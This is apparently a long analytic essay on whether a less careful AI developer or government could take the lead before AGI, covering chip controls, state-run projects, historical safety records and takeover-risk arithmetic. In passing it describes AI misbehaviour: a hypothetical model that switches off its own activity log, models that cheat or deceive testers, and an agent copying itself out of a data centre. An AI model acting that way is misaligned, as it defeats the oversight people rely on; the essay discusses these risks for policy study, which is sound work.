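A new technical approach has already caused the lead to change hands once. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It beat Anthropic's record on the index by 6.6 points. Scores on the index have since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. But DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI's. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than the ordinary model DeepSeek had released the month before.

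In that case the winner was another of today's leaders. The next approach could come from anywhere, especially if progress stalls and many groups are searching for the missing idea. The leaders would still have an advantage, because they could copy a published idea and run it on far more chips. To stay ahead, an outsider would have to keep its method secret or already have plenty of computing power.

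Forethought thinks that on longer timelines AI could go through a "winter" in which the companies' valuations crash. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two best safety scores, look the most exposed because they depend heavily on investors and lenders. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, and a Chinese company might have its government's support.

Copying helps followers catch up but doesn't usually put them in front, because a company that learns mainly from a rival's model will struggle to pass it. However, a copier only a few months behind could overtake the leader with one good idea of its own. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. CTV News reports that US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. The timing limits how much Moonshot could have gained,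 since Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3 and the US government suspended Fable 5 for several of those weeks.

In the longer run, the biggest threat to the American companies' lead may be cheap Chinese chips. Forethought considers China much more likely to lead if it can make advanced chips at home. It also expects that the later AI research is automated, the more the race will depend on mass-producing chips, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to ciw.news.

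### Controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent such chips remotely from data centres in other countries. A rule meant to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

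Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. An operator can't avoid it by spreading the work across several linked data centres. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, with an exception for American companies.

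Losing rented chips could force a Chinese company such as Moonshot to release new models less often. If each new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out, and the company releases one every six months, its best model is eight months behind on average. With a release every twelve months, it is eleven months behind on average, and seventeen just before the next release. This assumes that new models would still be five months behind at release, but they might be further behind if Moonshot has fewer chips to train them.

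Enforcing the chip ban will be difficult. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agrees to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Thirty-two servers would be far too few to train a frontier model, but other deals may never be discovered.

Even perfectly enforced chip export controls would protect today's leaders only from Chinese competitors, not from Meta, xAI or a new American company. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. If Chinese manufacturers take ten years to catch up, the controls will have worked should AGI arrive by 2030, but may have made little difference should it arrive in 2041.

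### Three dates for automated AI research

Forethought considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 or of 2045.

In the 2027 scenario the world looks much as it does now. One of today's American front-runners very likely leads, and progress then speeds up mainly through better software, which favours whoever already has the best models. By 2035 an American project is still the most likely leader, though not necessarily one from today's companies. Current methods may have reached their limits by then, and there is a substantial chance that China leads. By 2045 Forethought thinks the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

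One of its researchers estimated the chance that the United States rather than China wins the race to AGI. Another estimated the chance that each country gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a different question because it is possible that neither will.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | United States wins the race | United States gains decisive advantage | China gains decisive advantage |
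|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 95% | 85% | 10% |
| 2035 | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| 2045 | 50% | 35% | 50% |

These are guesses from a back-of-the-envelope calculation in what Forethought calls a "rough research note". But both researchers expect the American advantage to be smaller the later AI research is automated. In the first column, the chance of an American win falls by about 2% of its value each year from 2027 to 2035, and by almost 5% a year after that.

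The first column overstates the chance that one of today's three leaders builds AGI first, because it also counts wins by Meta, xAI or the Pentagon as wins for the United States. That chance must be below 80% in 2035 and below 50% in 2045, unless Forethought is wrong about China.

### A yearly rate of turnover

Suppose that the chance of the lead leaving today's group is the same every year, and call it *h*. The probability that the group has kept the lead for *T* years is

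$$P(\text{still leading}) = (1-h)^T$$

At 5% a year, the group still leads after ten years with probability 0.60. At 10% a year it is 0.35.

| Years until AGI | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The record since 2023 can't show which rate is closer to the truth. The chance of the lead staying among the three companies for the 3.7 years since GPT-4 would be 83% at a rate of 5% a year, 68% at 10%, and still about a quarter at 30%. So even if the lead has never left the group, the companies' position could be either fairly secure or weak.

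The formula also assumes that a lost lead is never regained. But only the lead at the time AGI arrives matters here, so a company could fall behind in 2030 and recover by 2035 without affecting the outcome, provided AGI had not arrived in between. Anthropic and Google have each lost the record and retaken it, though the record only passed between members of the group. If the group had a 10% chance each year of regaining a lost lead, its probability of leading after ten years would rise from 0.60 to 0.73 at the lower rate, and from 0.35 to 0.55 at the higher one.

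A constant rate is unrealistic too. The lead is probably more likely to change hands in years when a new technical approach appears or funding collapses, and the chance could drop almost to zero once AI speeds up the leader's research. A company might also join the leading group without taking the lead. This matters more if the least careful company at the frontier creates most of the risk. By Artificial Analysis's count, four followers reached the frontier within six weeks in the summer of 2026, though none of them had overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI.

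Over two or three years, then, the case for fearing that a less careful developer will take the lead is weak. Even at 10% a year, the group would have a nearly three in four chance of still being in front after three years. Over twenty years the case is much stronger, since at either rate the lead would more likely than not have gone to somebody else. People debating timelines online in 2023 made the same distinction about China. One commenter thought China's chance to catch up mattered a lot if AGI was 30 years away, but much less if it was 10. Another believed American companies were several years ahead. The gap has since averaged about seven months, so ten years now looks like plenty of time for a Chinese company to take the lead.

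## Whether a state would be more or less careful

A government could also take the lead, even if no rival company caught up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom predicted that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a sudden leap in ability, because their security would depend on it. He thought a powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, bribery or even conquest.

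Forethought likewise thinks government control is more likely the longer AGI takes. Officials need time to understand what AI can do, and then to find money, staff and legal powers. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects no major US government investment in AI safety research by then and no binding international agreement on the most powerful AI. The companies would still be making most of the decisions.

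Even so, outright nationalisation may remain unlikely. Private investors have put more than $1 trillion into frontier AI, and tens of thousands of people work on it. A government would find an industry of that size much harder to absorb than a wartime physics laboratory, and it could get most of the control it wanted by giving orders to companies that stayed private. Cyber weapons developed in roughly this way, with contractors building many of them and governments directing the largest attacks.

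### Running, directing and regulating

Take Larkfield, the invented company whose testers found that its new model sometimes switches off its own activity log. If the government only regulates Larkfield, the company's managers decide whether to launch, within rules that apply to every developer. If the government directs Larkfield closely, the shareholders still own the company, but an official can order the managers to launch, wait or build something else. In a state-run project, both the testers and the people who decide whether to listen to them work for the government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalising existing developers as one route to a national project, alongside a new government project and a public-private partnership.

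In 2026 the US government began to direct AI companies in some cases. During its dispute with Anthropic over military use, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government give orders to private industry. The administration later pressured Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

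Government part-ownership of AI companies is also under discussion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that President Trump was open to it in June. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, writes that a month later Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that the leading AI companies each give the government a 5% stake. Shares would give officials a financial reason to want fast growth, but a fairly weak one. A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $50 billion, so a pause that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the government $10 billion, a very small sum compared with the federal budget.

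People who want public ownership often have aims other than preventing takeover. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs while people's jobs and freedom are at stake. A publicly owned project could meet that objection and still be careless about safety.

### Why a government might be less careful

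A state-run project would probably be secret. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he could explain why publicly, and Evan Hubinger could publish his estimate of the risk while still working there. In a classified project, either might have faced prosecution for explaining what worried him. Outside researchers would also be unable to test the models, and they already expect to have less influence over a government than over today's companies.

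The US government keeps some of its AI testing secret. Mullick (2026), in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, reports that a presidential order in June created classified benchmarks for advanced models. In August, the White House completed a framework for testing such models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy, since an attacker could learn something from a published test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, or a developer could learn how to pass it. But the secrecy also means that outsiders can't check whether the tests cover loss of control at all.

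Military aims are another worry, because a military may want abilities that a safety team is trying to contain. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that both the United States and China are testing frontier models for offensive hacking. A model that refuses to break into computers is safer but can't be used for this purpose.

A national project could also frighten other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rival states might expect it to be used against them, and respond by threatening conflict or by racing and taking shortcuts on safety. Such races can also continue after the original reason for them is gone. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, yet only one of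 these scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left for reasons of conscience.

### Why a government might be more careful

A government does not depend on next quarter's sales, and it can stop its own companies from racing each other. Suppose three American companies are two months apart and the nearest Chinese developer is seven months behind the leader. The leading company can pause for two months before it loses first place, while a government that controlled all three could pause them together for seven months before the Chinese developer caught up.

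In principle, a state can also protect a project better. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If thieves can copy a model within weeks, the leader's seven-month lead gives it very little advantage. The report describes growing calls for government help with security, up to a "Manhattan Project for AGI", which a commission that advises the US Congress on China has formally recommended. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the original Manhattan Project's plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy.

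A company can only ask its foreign rivals to stop, but governments can make treaties, and a treaty might allow a much longer pause than any lead over rivals would.

### Warheads, anthrax and reactors

Nobody can test either case on AGI yet, but governments have run other programmes in which one mistake could kill a great many people. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied one of them, the US nuclear arsenal, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of its accidents and near misses. He chose the arsenal as a hard case for pessimists because no American weapon had ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and he still sided with them.

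One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to jets armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had started. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

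The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, but its list is probably incomplete. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser cites a government study that found at least 1,200 weapons were involved in significant incidents between 1950 and early 1968. In one of the worst, a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding, but the public could not read his memo until 2013.

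Sagan found that the military learned slowly because reports tended to blame individuals and secrecy made the reports hard to challenge. It did learn some things. After a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland in January 1968 and scattered plutonium over the ice, the air force stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was worse. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the programme, heard that one shift had removed a clogged filter and left a note, but that the next shift started the machinery without replacing the filter. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records. Boris Yeltsin, who was the regional party chief at the time, admitted in 1992, as Russia's president,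 that the military was responsible.

The plant's weapons work violated a treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing, and could do so because the treaty did not provide for inspections. A state's power to make treaties is therefore an advantage only if the other side can check that it is complying.

Chernobyl is a test of whether removing the profit motive makes people careful. The plant belonged to the Soviet state, but it still had to deliver electricity. On 25 April 1986 a grid controller in Kyiv delayed a planned safety test by about nine hours because the region needed the power, so a less prepared night shift carried it out. The reactor exploded early the next morning. About thirty people died within months, and later estimates of deaths from cancer run into the thousands. Because of a flaw in the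 control rods, inserting them to shut down the reactor could briefly raise its power. Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. The international inquiry into the disaster introduced the term "safety culture".

The US Navy's reactor programme has a far better record. The Navy says its ships have accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years since 1955 without a reactor accident. If accidents happened once every 2,300 reactor-years on average, the chance of having none over that period would be about 5%. Two of the Navy's nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, killing 228 men, but neither loss began with a reactor accident.

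The Soviet navy used similar technology for the same purpose and had fatal reactor accidents. In 1961 the submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant at sea. It had no backup cooling system, so the crew improvised one, and eight of them died of radiation within weeks. In 1985 a submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok, killing ten people.

### What separated them

Both navies were secretive and were racing each other. Secrecy and rivalry may make it harder to be careful, but they can't explain why one navy was so much more careful than the other.

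Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the American naval reactor programme for more than thirty years, had unusual powers. His office was responsible for each reactor from its design until the Navy scrapped it. He interviewed officers himself before they could join, and reports of faults came directly to him. He also held a post in the civilian agency that oversaw atomic energy, so the Navy's commanders could not easily overrule him. When a reactor cooled by liquid sodium leaked in one submarine, he had it replaced with the more dependable water-cooled kind.

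At Chernobyl, the operators did not get usable information about the flaw, and nobody independent had the power to shut the reactors down until someone fixed it. At Sverdlovsk, one shift's warning did not reach the next, and the state afterwards punished nobody for hiding the truth. The American record with bombers was mixed. Engineers kept pressing for safer weapons and eventually got many of them, but for years the military resisted anything that might make a bomb less certain to work.

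A state-run AGI project would therefore be more reassuring if its safety office could stop the work, heard bad news early and did not answer to the people responsible for moving quickly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, recommends seven safety features. It says that private companies may be unable to make very powerful AI safe, but that an incautious government project could harm national security more than the status quo would.

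Even someone like Rickover might struggle with AGI. His engineers understood the physics of their reactors, whereas AI developers don't fully understand how their models work. He also had time to train people, but a government that took over the leading companies two months before AGI would inherit their habits and probably their staff.

### The United States

In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by his predecessor that required companies training large models to share the results of their safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls the revoked order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. The administration's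 AI Action Plan that July was mostly about speed, though it included research on how to understand and control AI systems. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

The government changed its position because of models that could find and exploit software flaws. By May 2026, Axios reported, the White House had spent a month arguing over how to regulate the release of such models, after more than a year of denouncing such rules. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that under a new order, issued on 2 June, companies could give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) notes that the arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to block a launch. Yet when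 Fable 5 was released a week after the order, officials restricted it within days, so the order was a poor guide to how they would act.

However, the officials acted because of hacking, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A government that worries mainly about foreign hackers might guard a dangerous model very well but trust it too much.

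### China

China's leaders have spoken more openly about losing control of AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for early warning and emergency response systems. That September a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of human control among the dangers. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for the state to monitor and assess risks from AI.

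The framework is only guidance, and China's most detailed binding rules have other aims. Since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment covers discrimination, privacy and some security problems, but much of it concerns political content. The rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China, a gap similar to the one in European law.

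China can make an industry slow down. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people, the government cut the top speed of high-speed trains and suspended approval of new lines. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did, though the decision was easier for China because it didn't build the plane.

The Chinese government has a worse record with bad news. After the Wenzhou train crash, workers buried part of the wreckage before investigators had finished, and dug it up only after a public outcry. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. The government withdrew the reprimand after he had died of the disease. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who saw a model deceiving its testers might reasonably hesitate to tell anyone, as might an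 American with a security clearance.

### The talks of 2026

The US and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Reuters reported in September that officials were preparing the first talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, names the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as leader of the American side. An earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024 went badly, partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

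During Xi's state visit to Washington later that September, the governments formally established the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Neither government promised to test, limit or stop anything. The incident channel could still matter a great deal if an escaped AI agent attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide within hours whether the US military had sent it.

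After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement is informal, like the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

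Even a binding version would do little about AI takeover, because a person could approve every missile launch while an AI system copied itself out of a company's data centre. According to a commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, China has yet to set out clear public aims for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda. So far the talks are better evidence that both governments want to avoid a crisis than that either would give up an advantage for safety.

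### Care and political values

If the Chinese state took over AI development, its priorities would matter more than those of Chinese developers, who score well below today's leaders on safety. The Chinese government's record is mixed in much the same way as the American government's. Many people who want the United States to stay ahead nonetheless assume that a Chinese leader in AI would be less careful.

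Much of the worry is about what China would do with AI that worked. Forethought's researchers estimate that if China gained a decisive strategic advantage, the chance of extreme concentration of power, with fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources, would be roughly 50%. One of them puts the chance of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, and at 7% if that happens by 2045. All these estimates assume that AI takeover has been avoided, so they don't indicate which government would be better at avoiding it.

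Some people prefer an American lead because they want the leading developers to trust each other. One participant in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI thought that a few companies in one country would find it easier to avoid a race at the end. This mattered more to them than whether Chinese labs were less safe or China had worse values. It is a real argument about takeover, but it counts against having two rival countries at the frontier and would apply equally if all the leading companies were Chinese.

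An authoritarian government also has a reason to fear AI takeover. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that nobody can challenge its hold on China, and an AI system that escaped human control would seriously threaten that hold. This fear would make the Party careful only if its officials heard about problems in time, and they might not if reporting a failure could end someone's career.

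On present evidence, the claim that China would be less careful if it led in AI rests more on a judgement about political values than on what is known about safety. That judgement may well be right. A government could take great care to prevent an AI takeover and then use the same systems to make itself impossible to remove. That possibility is a strong reason to oppose a Chinese lead, but it should not count as evidence that China would lose control of its AI.

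## Whether a less careful leader would outweigh what extra time buys

AGI arriving in 2041 could be safer than AGI arriving in 2028, even if a less careful company or government is leading by then. A less careful leader would raise the risk of AI takeover, but thirteen more years might lower the risk under any leader by more than that.

### The break-even cut

Suppose AGI arrives *T* years from now. The risk of takeover is

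$$R(T)=\sum_i p_i(T)\,r_i(T)$$

The sum runs over every company or state *i* that might be leading by then. Here *p*ᵢ(*T*) is the probability that *i* leads, which adds up to 1 across all *i*, and *r*ᵢ(*T*) is the probability of takeover if *i* leads. People who fear later leaders mostly worry about how a longer timeline changes *p*, while people who want more time hope it will lower *r*.

Take just two kinds of leader, with invented numbers. A careful leader carries a 10% risk of takeover and a less careful one carries 20%. The chance that a careful developer leads is 0.9 if AGI arrives in two years and 0.5 if it arrives in fifteen, which is close to what a 5% yearly chance of losing the lead would produce. If time changes nothing else, the risk is

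$$0.9\times10\%+0.1\times20\%=11\%$$

for the early date and

$$0.5\times10\%+0.5\times20\%=15\%$$

for the late one. To make up the difference, the extra thirteen years must cut every leader's risk by 1 − 11/15, or about 27%. That is roughly 2.4% a year. If the less careful leader carries only a 12% risk, the total rises from 10.2% to 11%, and a cut of about 7% is enough.

The table gives the break-even cut under some other assumptions. In every case the careful leader carries a 10% risk and has a 0.9 chance of leading at the early date.

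| Risk with the less careful leader | Careful leader's chance at the late date: 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| 20% | 15% | 27% | 35% |
| 50% | 36% | 53% | 63% |

Over these ranges, the gap between the two leaders matters more than the chance that the lead changes hands. The break-even cut depends on the ratio of their risks, so doubling both, from 10% and 20% to 20% and 40%, leaves it at 27%. A pessimist and an optimist about AI can therefore agree on that cut.

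A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used almost exactly those doubled figures to explain why Anthropic might not want to stop alone. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds it quickly, and 60% if anyone else does, stopping is a bad bet. Another commenter guessed that Amodei puts the risk with Anthropic in front much lower, possibly under 1%. If the risk is 1% with the careful leader and 20% with the other, the extra years would have to cut everyone's risk by 72%. Both commenters were guessing at somebody else's beliefs, but the more someone trusts today's leaders to build AGI safely, the more added risk they should see in a less careful company taking over the lead.

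Amodei thinks the gap between developers could be large. In his November essay he writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. Lifland doubts that this is possible soon. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If they are right, even a careful leader would be very dangerous in 2028. With risks of 60% and 75%, for example, cutting the risk by 9% would make the late date as safe as the early one.

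Today's leaders get better safety grades than their followers, and most of their models cheat less, so a less careful leader would probably carry more risk. The available evidence can't settle how much more, because nobody knows how to convert a safety grade or a cheating rate into a probability of takeover.

There is even less evidence about how much extra time would lower each leader's risk. There are records of which companies have led and comparisons of how careful they are, but no data on how much a year of safety research reduces the chance of an event that has never happened. The risk might not fall at all.

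Extra time could also reduce risk more for some leaders than for others. If safety research improves but less careful developers ignore it, only the careful leader's risk falls, and it would have to fall by 80%, from 10% to 2%, to bring the late total back to 11%. If laws instead force careless developers to do what careful ones already do, the less careful leader's risk would only have to fall by 40%, from 20% to 12%, to reach the same total. In the late scenario, a safety method that careless developers use is therefore worth much more than one that only an already careful company would use.

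### What the extra years might buy

Forethought thinks it "quite likely" that the risk of takeover is lower on longer timelines. It expects more money and more researchers to go into preventing takeover. It also expects help from eight to eighteen more years of progress in fields such as mathematics, philosophy and cybersecurity, perhaps with AI speeding up the work.

Its other main reason is that takeoff would probably be slower. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing AI research about as well as people to far surpassing them. AI could speed up its own improvement by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to build chip factories. Software can improve within days, while building a factory takes years, and Forethought expects AI to automate the faster kinds of improvement first. Also, if each advance is hard to find, AGI takes longer to arrive and progress after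 it is slower too.

A slower takeoff should help because many plans for controlling a powerful AI system rely on a weaker one that people already trust. The weaker system can monitor the stronger one for misbehaviour, evaluate its work during training and help secure the computers it runs on. This works less well if each new system is far more capable than the last. A slower takeoff would also give governments more time to notice a problem and respond.

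Forethought's main reason for doubt is that today's technical approach may be unusually safe, since models start by learning from human writing. An AI trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would not start that way. If an approach like that replaced today's by 2045, *r* could be higher for every leader, however careful.

Forethought doesn't list a less careful leader among its considerations when it judges the risk of takeover, although elsewhere in the same note it expects the front-runners to lose ground over time. Its judgement is therefore good support for the view that time lowers *r*, but it doesn't show that *r* would fall enough to make up for a change in *p*.

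The claim about takeoff also depends on why AGI is late. Cheaper chips could make a late takeoff faster, as some defenders of OpenAI's early start argue. Bostrom similarly worries that better chips and algorithms could accumulate during a pause and cause an explosive advance when it ends. This doesn't contradict Forethought if AGI can be hard to build in more than one way. Progress will probably stay slow near the end if AGI takes a thousand small improvements. But if it takes one missing idea, the world could spend twelve years building data centres before somebody finds it. Takeoff could then be very fast, which would make the extra years worth much less.

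AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example of how large the benefit of extra time could be. In it, outside assessors estimate a 75% chance of irreversible takeover if companies go through takeoff at full speed. If the US government made the companies keep their risk below a limit, while still staying ahead of China, the chance might fall to around 40%. That is a 47% cut, well above the 27% in the earlier example, though the group thinks a country acting alone could gain at most about a year. The figures are illustrative, and the group is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. The cut also depends on a law that makes companies use the time for safety, and a year in which every company kept racing would presumably reduce the risk much less.

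### The value of a future without takeover

Forethought also estimated how good the future would be if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. These estimates all assume that people have already avoided AI takeover, so they are not a ranking of how dangerous the three dates are.

Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, each multiplied four probabilities to get a rough chance of a nearly ideal future. These were the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, of good enough values having power, and of people then reflecting well and making good bargains with those who disagree. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well.

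| | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

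(Multiplying Mia's four figures for 2045 gives about 0.16 instead of the published 0.14, but 2045 still comes last.)

Both researchers rate 2035 best. They think an early, sudden takeoff makes it easier for a small group to seize power and gives people less time to decide what they want from AI. The main disadvantage of 2045 is that China or another authoritarian state is more likely to be in control. The estimates therefore depend on who leads, but because of what the leader would do with AI that obeyed it rather than how careful the leader would be about safety.

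The researchers have little confidence in the ranking and describe many of their inputs as "illegible guesses". Before doing the calculation, they expected longer timelines to rank higher. They say a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put the shortest timeline first. They think the useful lesson is to consider the value of the future as well as the chance of takeover.

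The date with the lowest risk of takeover may not be the one with the best chance of a nearly ideal future. Suppose the risk of takeover is 11% in 2027 and 15% in 2035. On Mia's figures, the chance of avoiding takeover and then reaching a nearly ideal future is 0.89 × 0.21 ≈ 0.19 for 2027 and 0.85 × 0.27 ≈ 0.23 for 2035, so 2035 is better even though takeover is more likely. The chance for 2045 would be only 0.14 even with no risk of takeover. Someone could therefore believe that a longer wait makes takeover less likely and still hope that AGI arrives before 2045.

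### Saving a lead for the end

A careful leader can also gain time near the end by pausing while it is ahead, a plan Scott Alexander described in 2023. A contributor to an online debate about pausing AI that year used that plan to argue that safety-conscious companies should not slow down early.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also thinks the value of time depends on which systems researchers have. He says that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone much or act coherently in the world. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight." This makes the years after 2026 more useful than as many years a decade ago, but it doesn't follow that each would be as useful as the one before.

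Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive once developers can study a finished AGI system before deploying it widely. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. Then the easy problems run out, and progress returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow. On this view, a month's pause at the right moment could be worth more than a year today. Losing a careful leader who was willing to pause then would be serious, and the thirteen years before AGI would be worth less than they seem.

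But Bostrom has a different reason for advising speed until then. He considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In his simplest model, AGI would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so launching it immediately is better than never launching it unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. A person who cares mainly about preventing takeover has no reason to accept that much risk in exchange for longer lives.

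The plan also makes a change of leader much more harmful only if careful companies have a long lead. Suppose that each month of pausing at the end removes 5% of the remaining risk, that a careful leader spends its whole lead this way, and that a less careful leader doesn't pause at all. If the careful leader is three months ahead, its risk falls from 10% to 8.6%. If it is two years ahead, its risk falls to 2.9%. In the earlier example, waiting for the late date had to cut every leader's risk by 27% to be justified. The required cut rises to 32% with the three-month lead and 60% with the two-year lead, assuming that the lead is equally long at both dates.

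Bostrom points out that it is currently unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only "a small number of months". A company with a three-month lead might get the first burst of progress that Bostrom expects, but it would miss most of the productive year after that. It would also have to recognise the right moment to use its lead, and being wrong by two months would waste most of it.

Rules that bind several companies could make the pause longer. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve AI further. In the forecasting model that Gould and Bostock used, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could pause for longer than its current lead. It puts China four to eight months behind, but expects China would need about a year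 to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers would have no new American models and methods to copy. Parrack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this advantage will matter more as AI takes over the research. But that computing power belongs to competing companies, so no single careful leader could rely on it when deciding whether to pause.

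According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a project would probably run a substantial risk of takeover on the way if it paused only after reaching the level at which it hopes to hand work over to AI safely. A project with a large lead could stop sooner and still have enough time later, but the distillation considers such a lead unlikely for a company acting alone.

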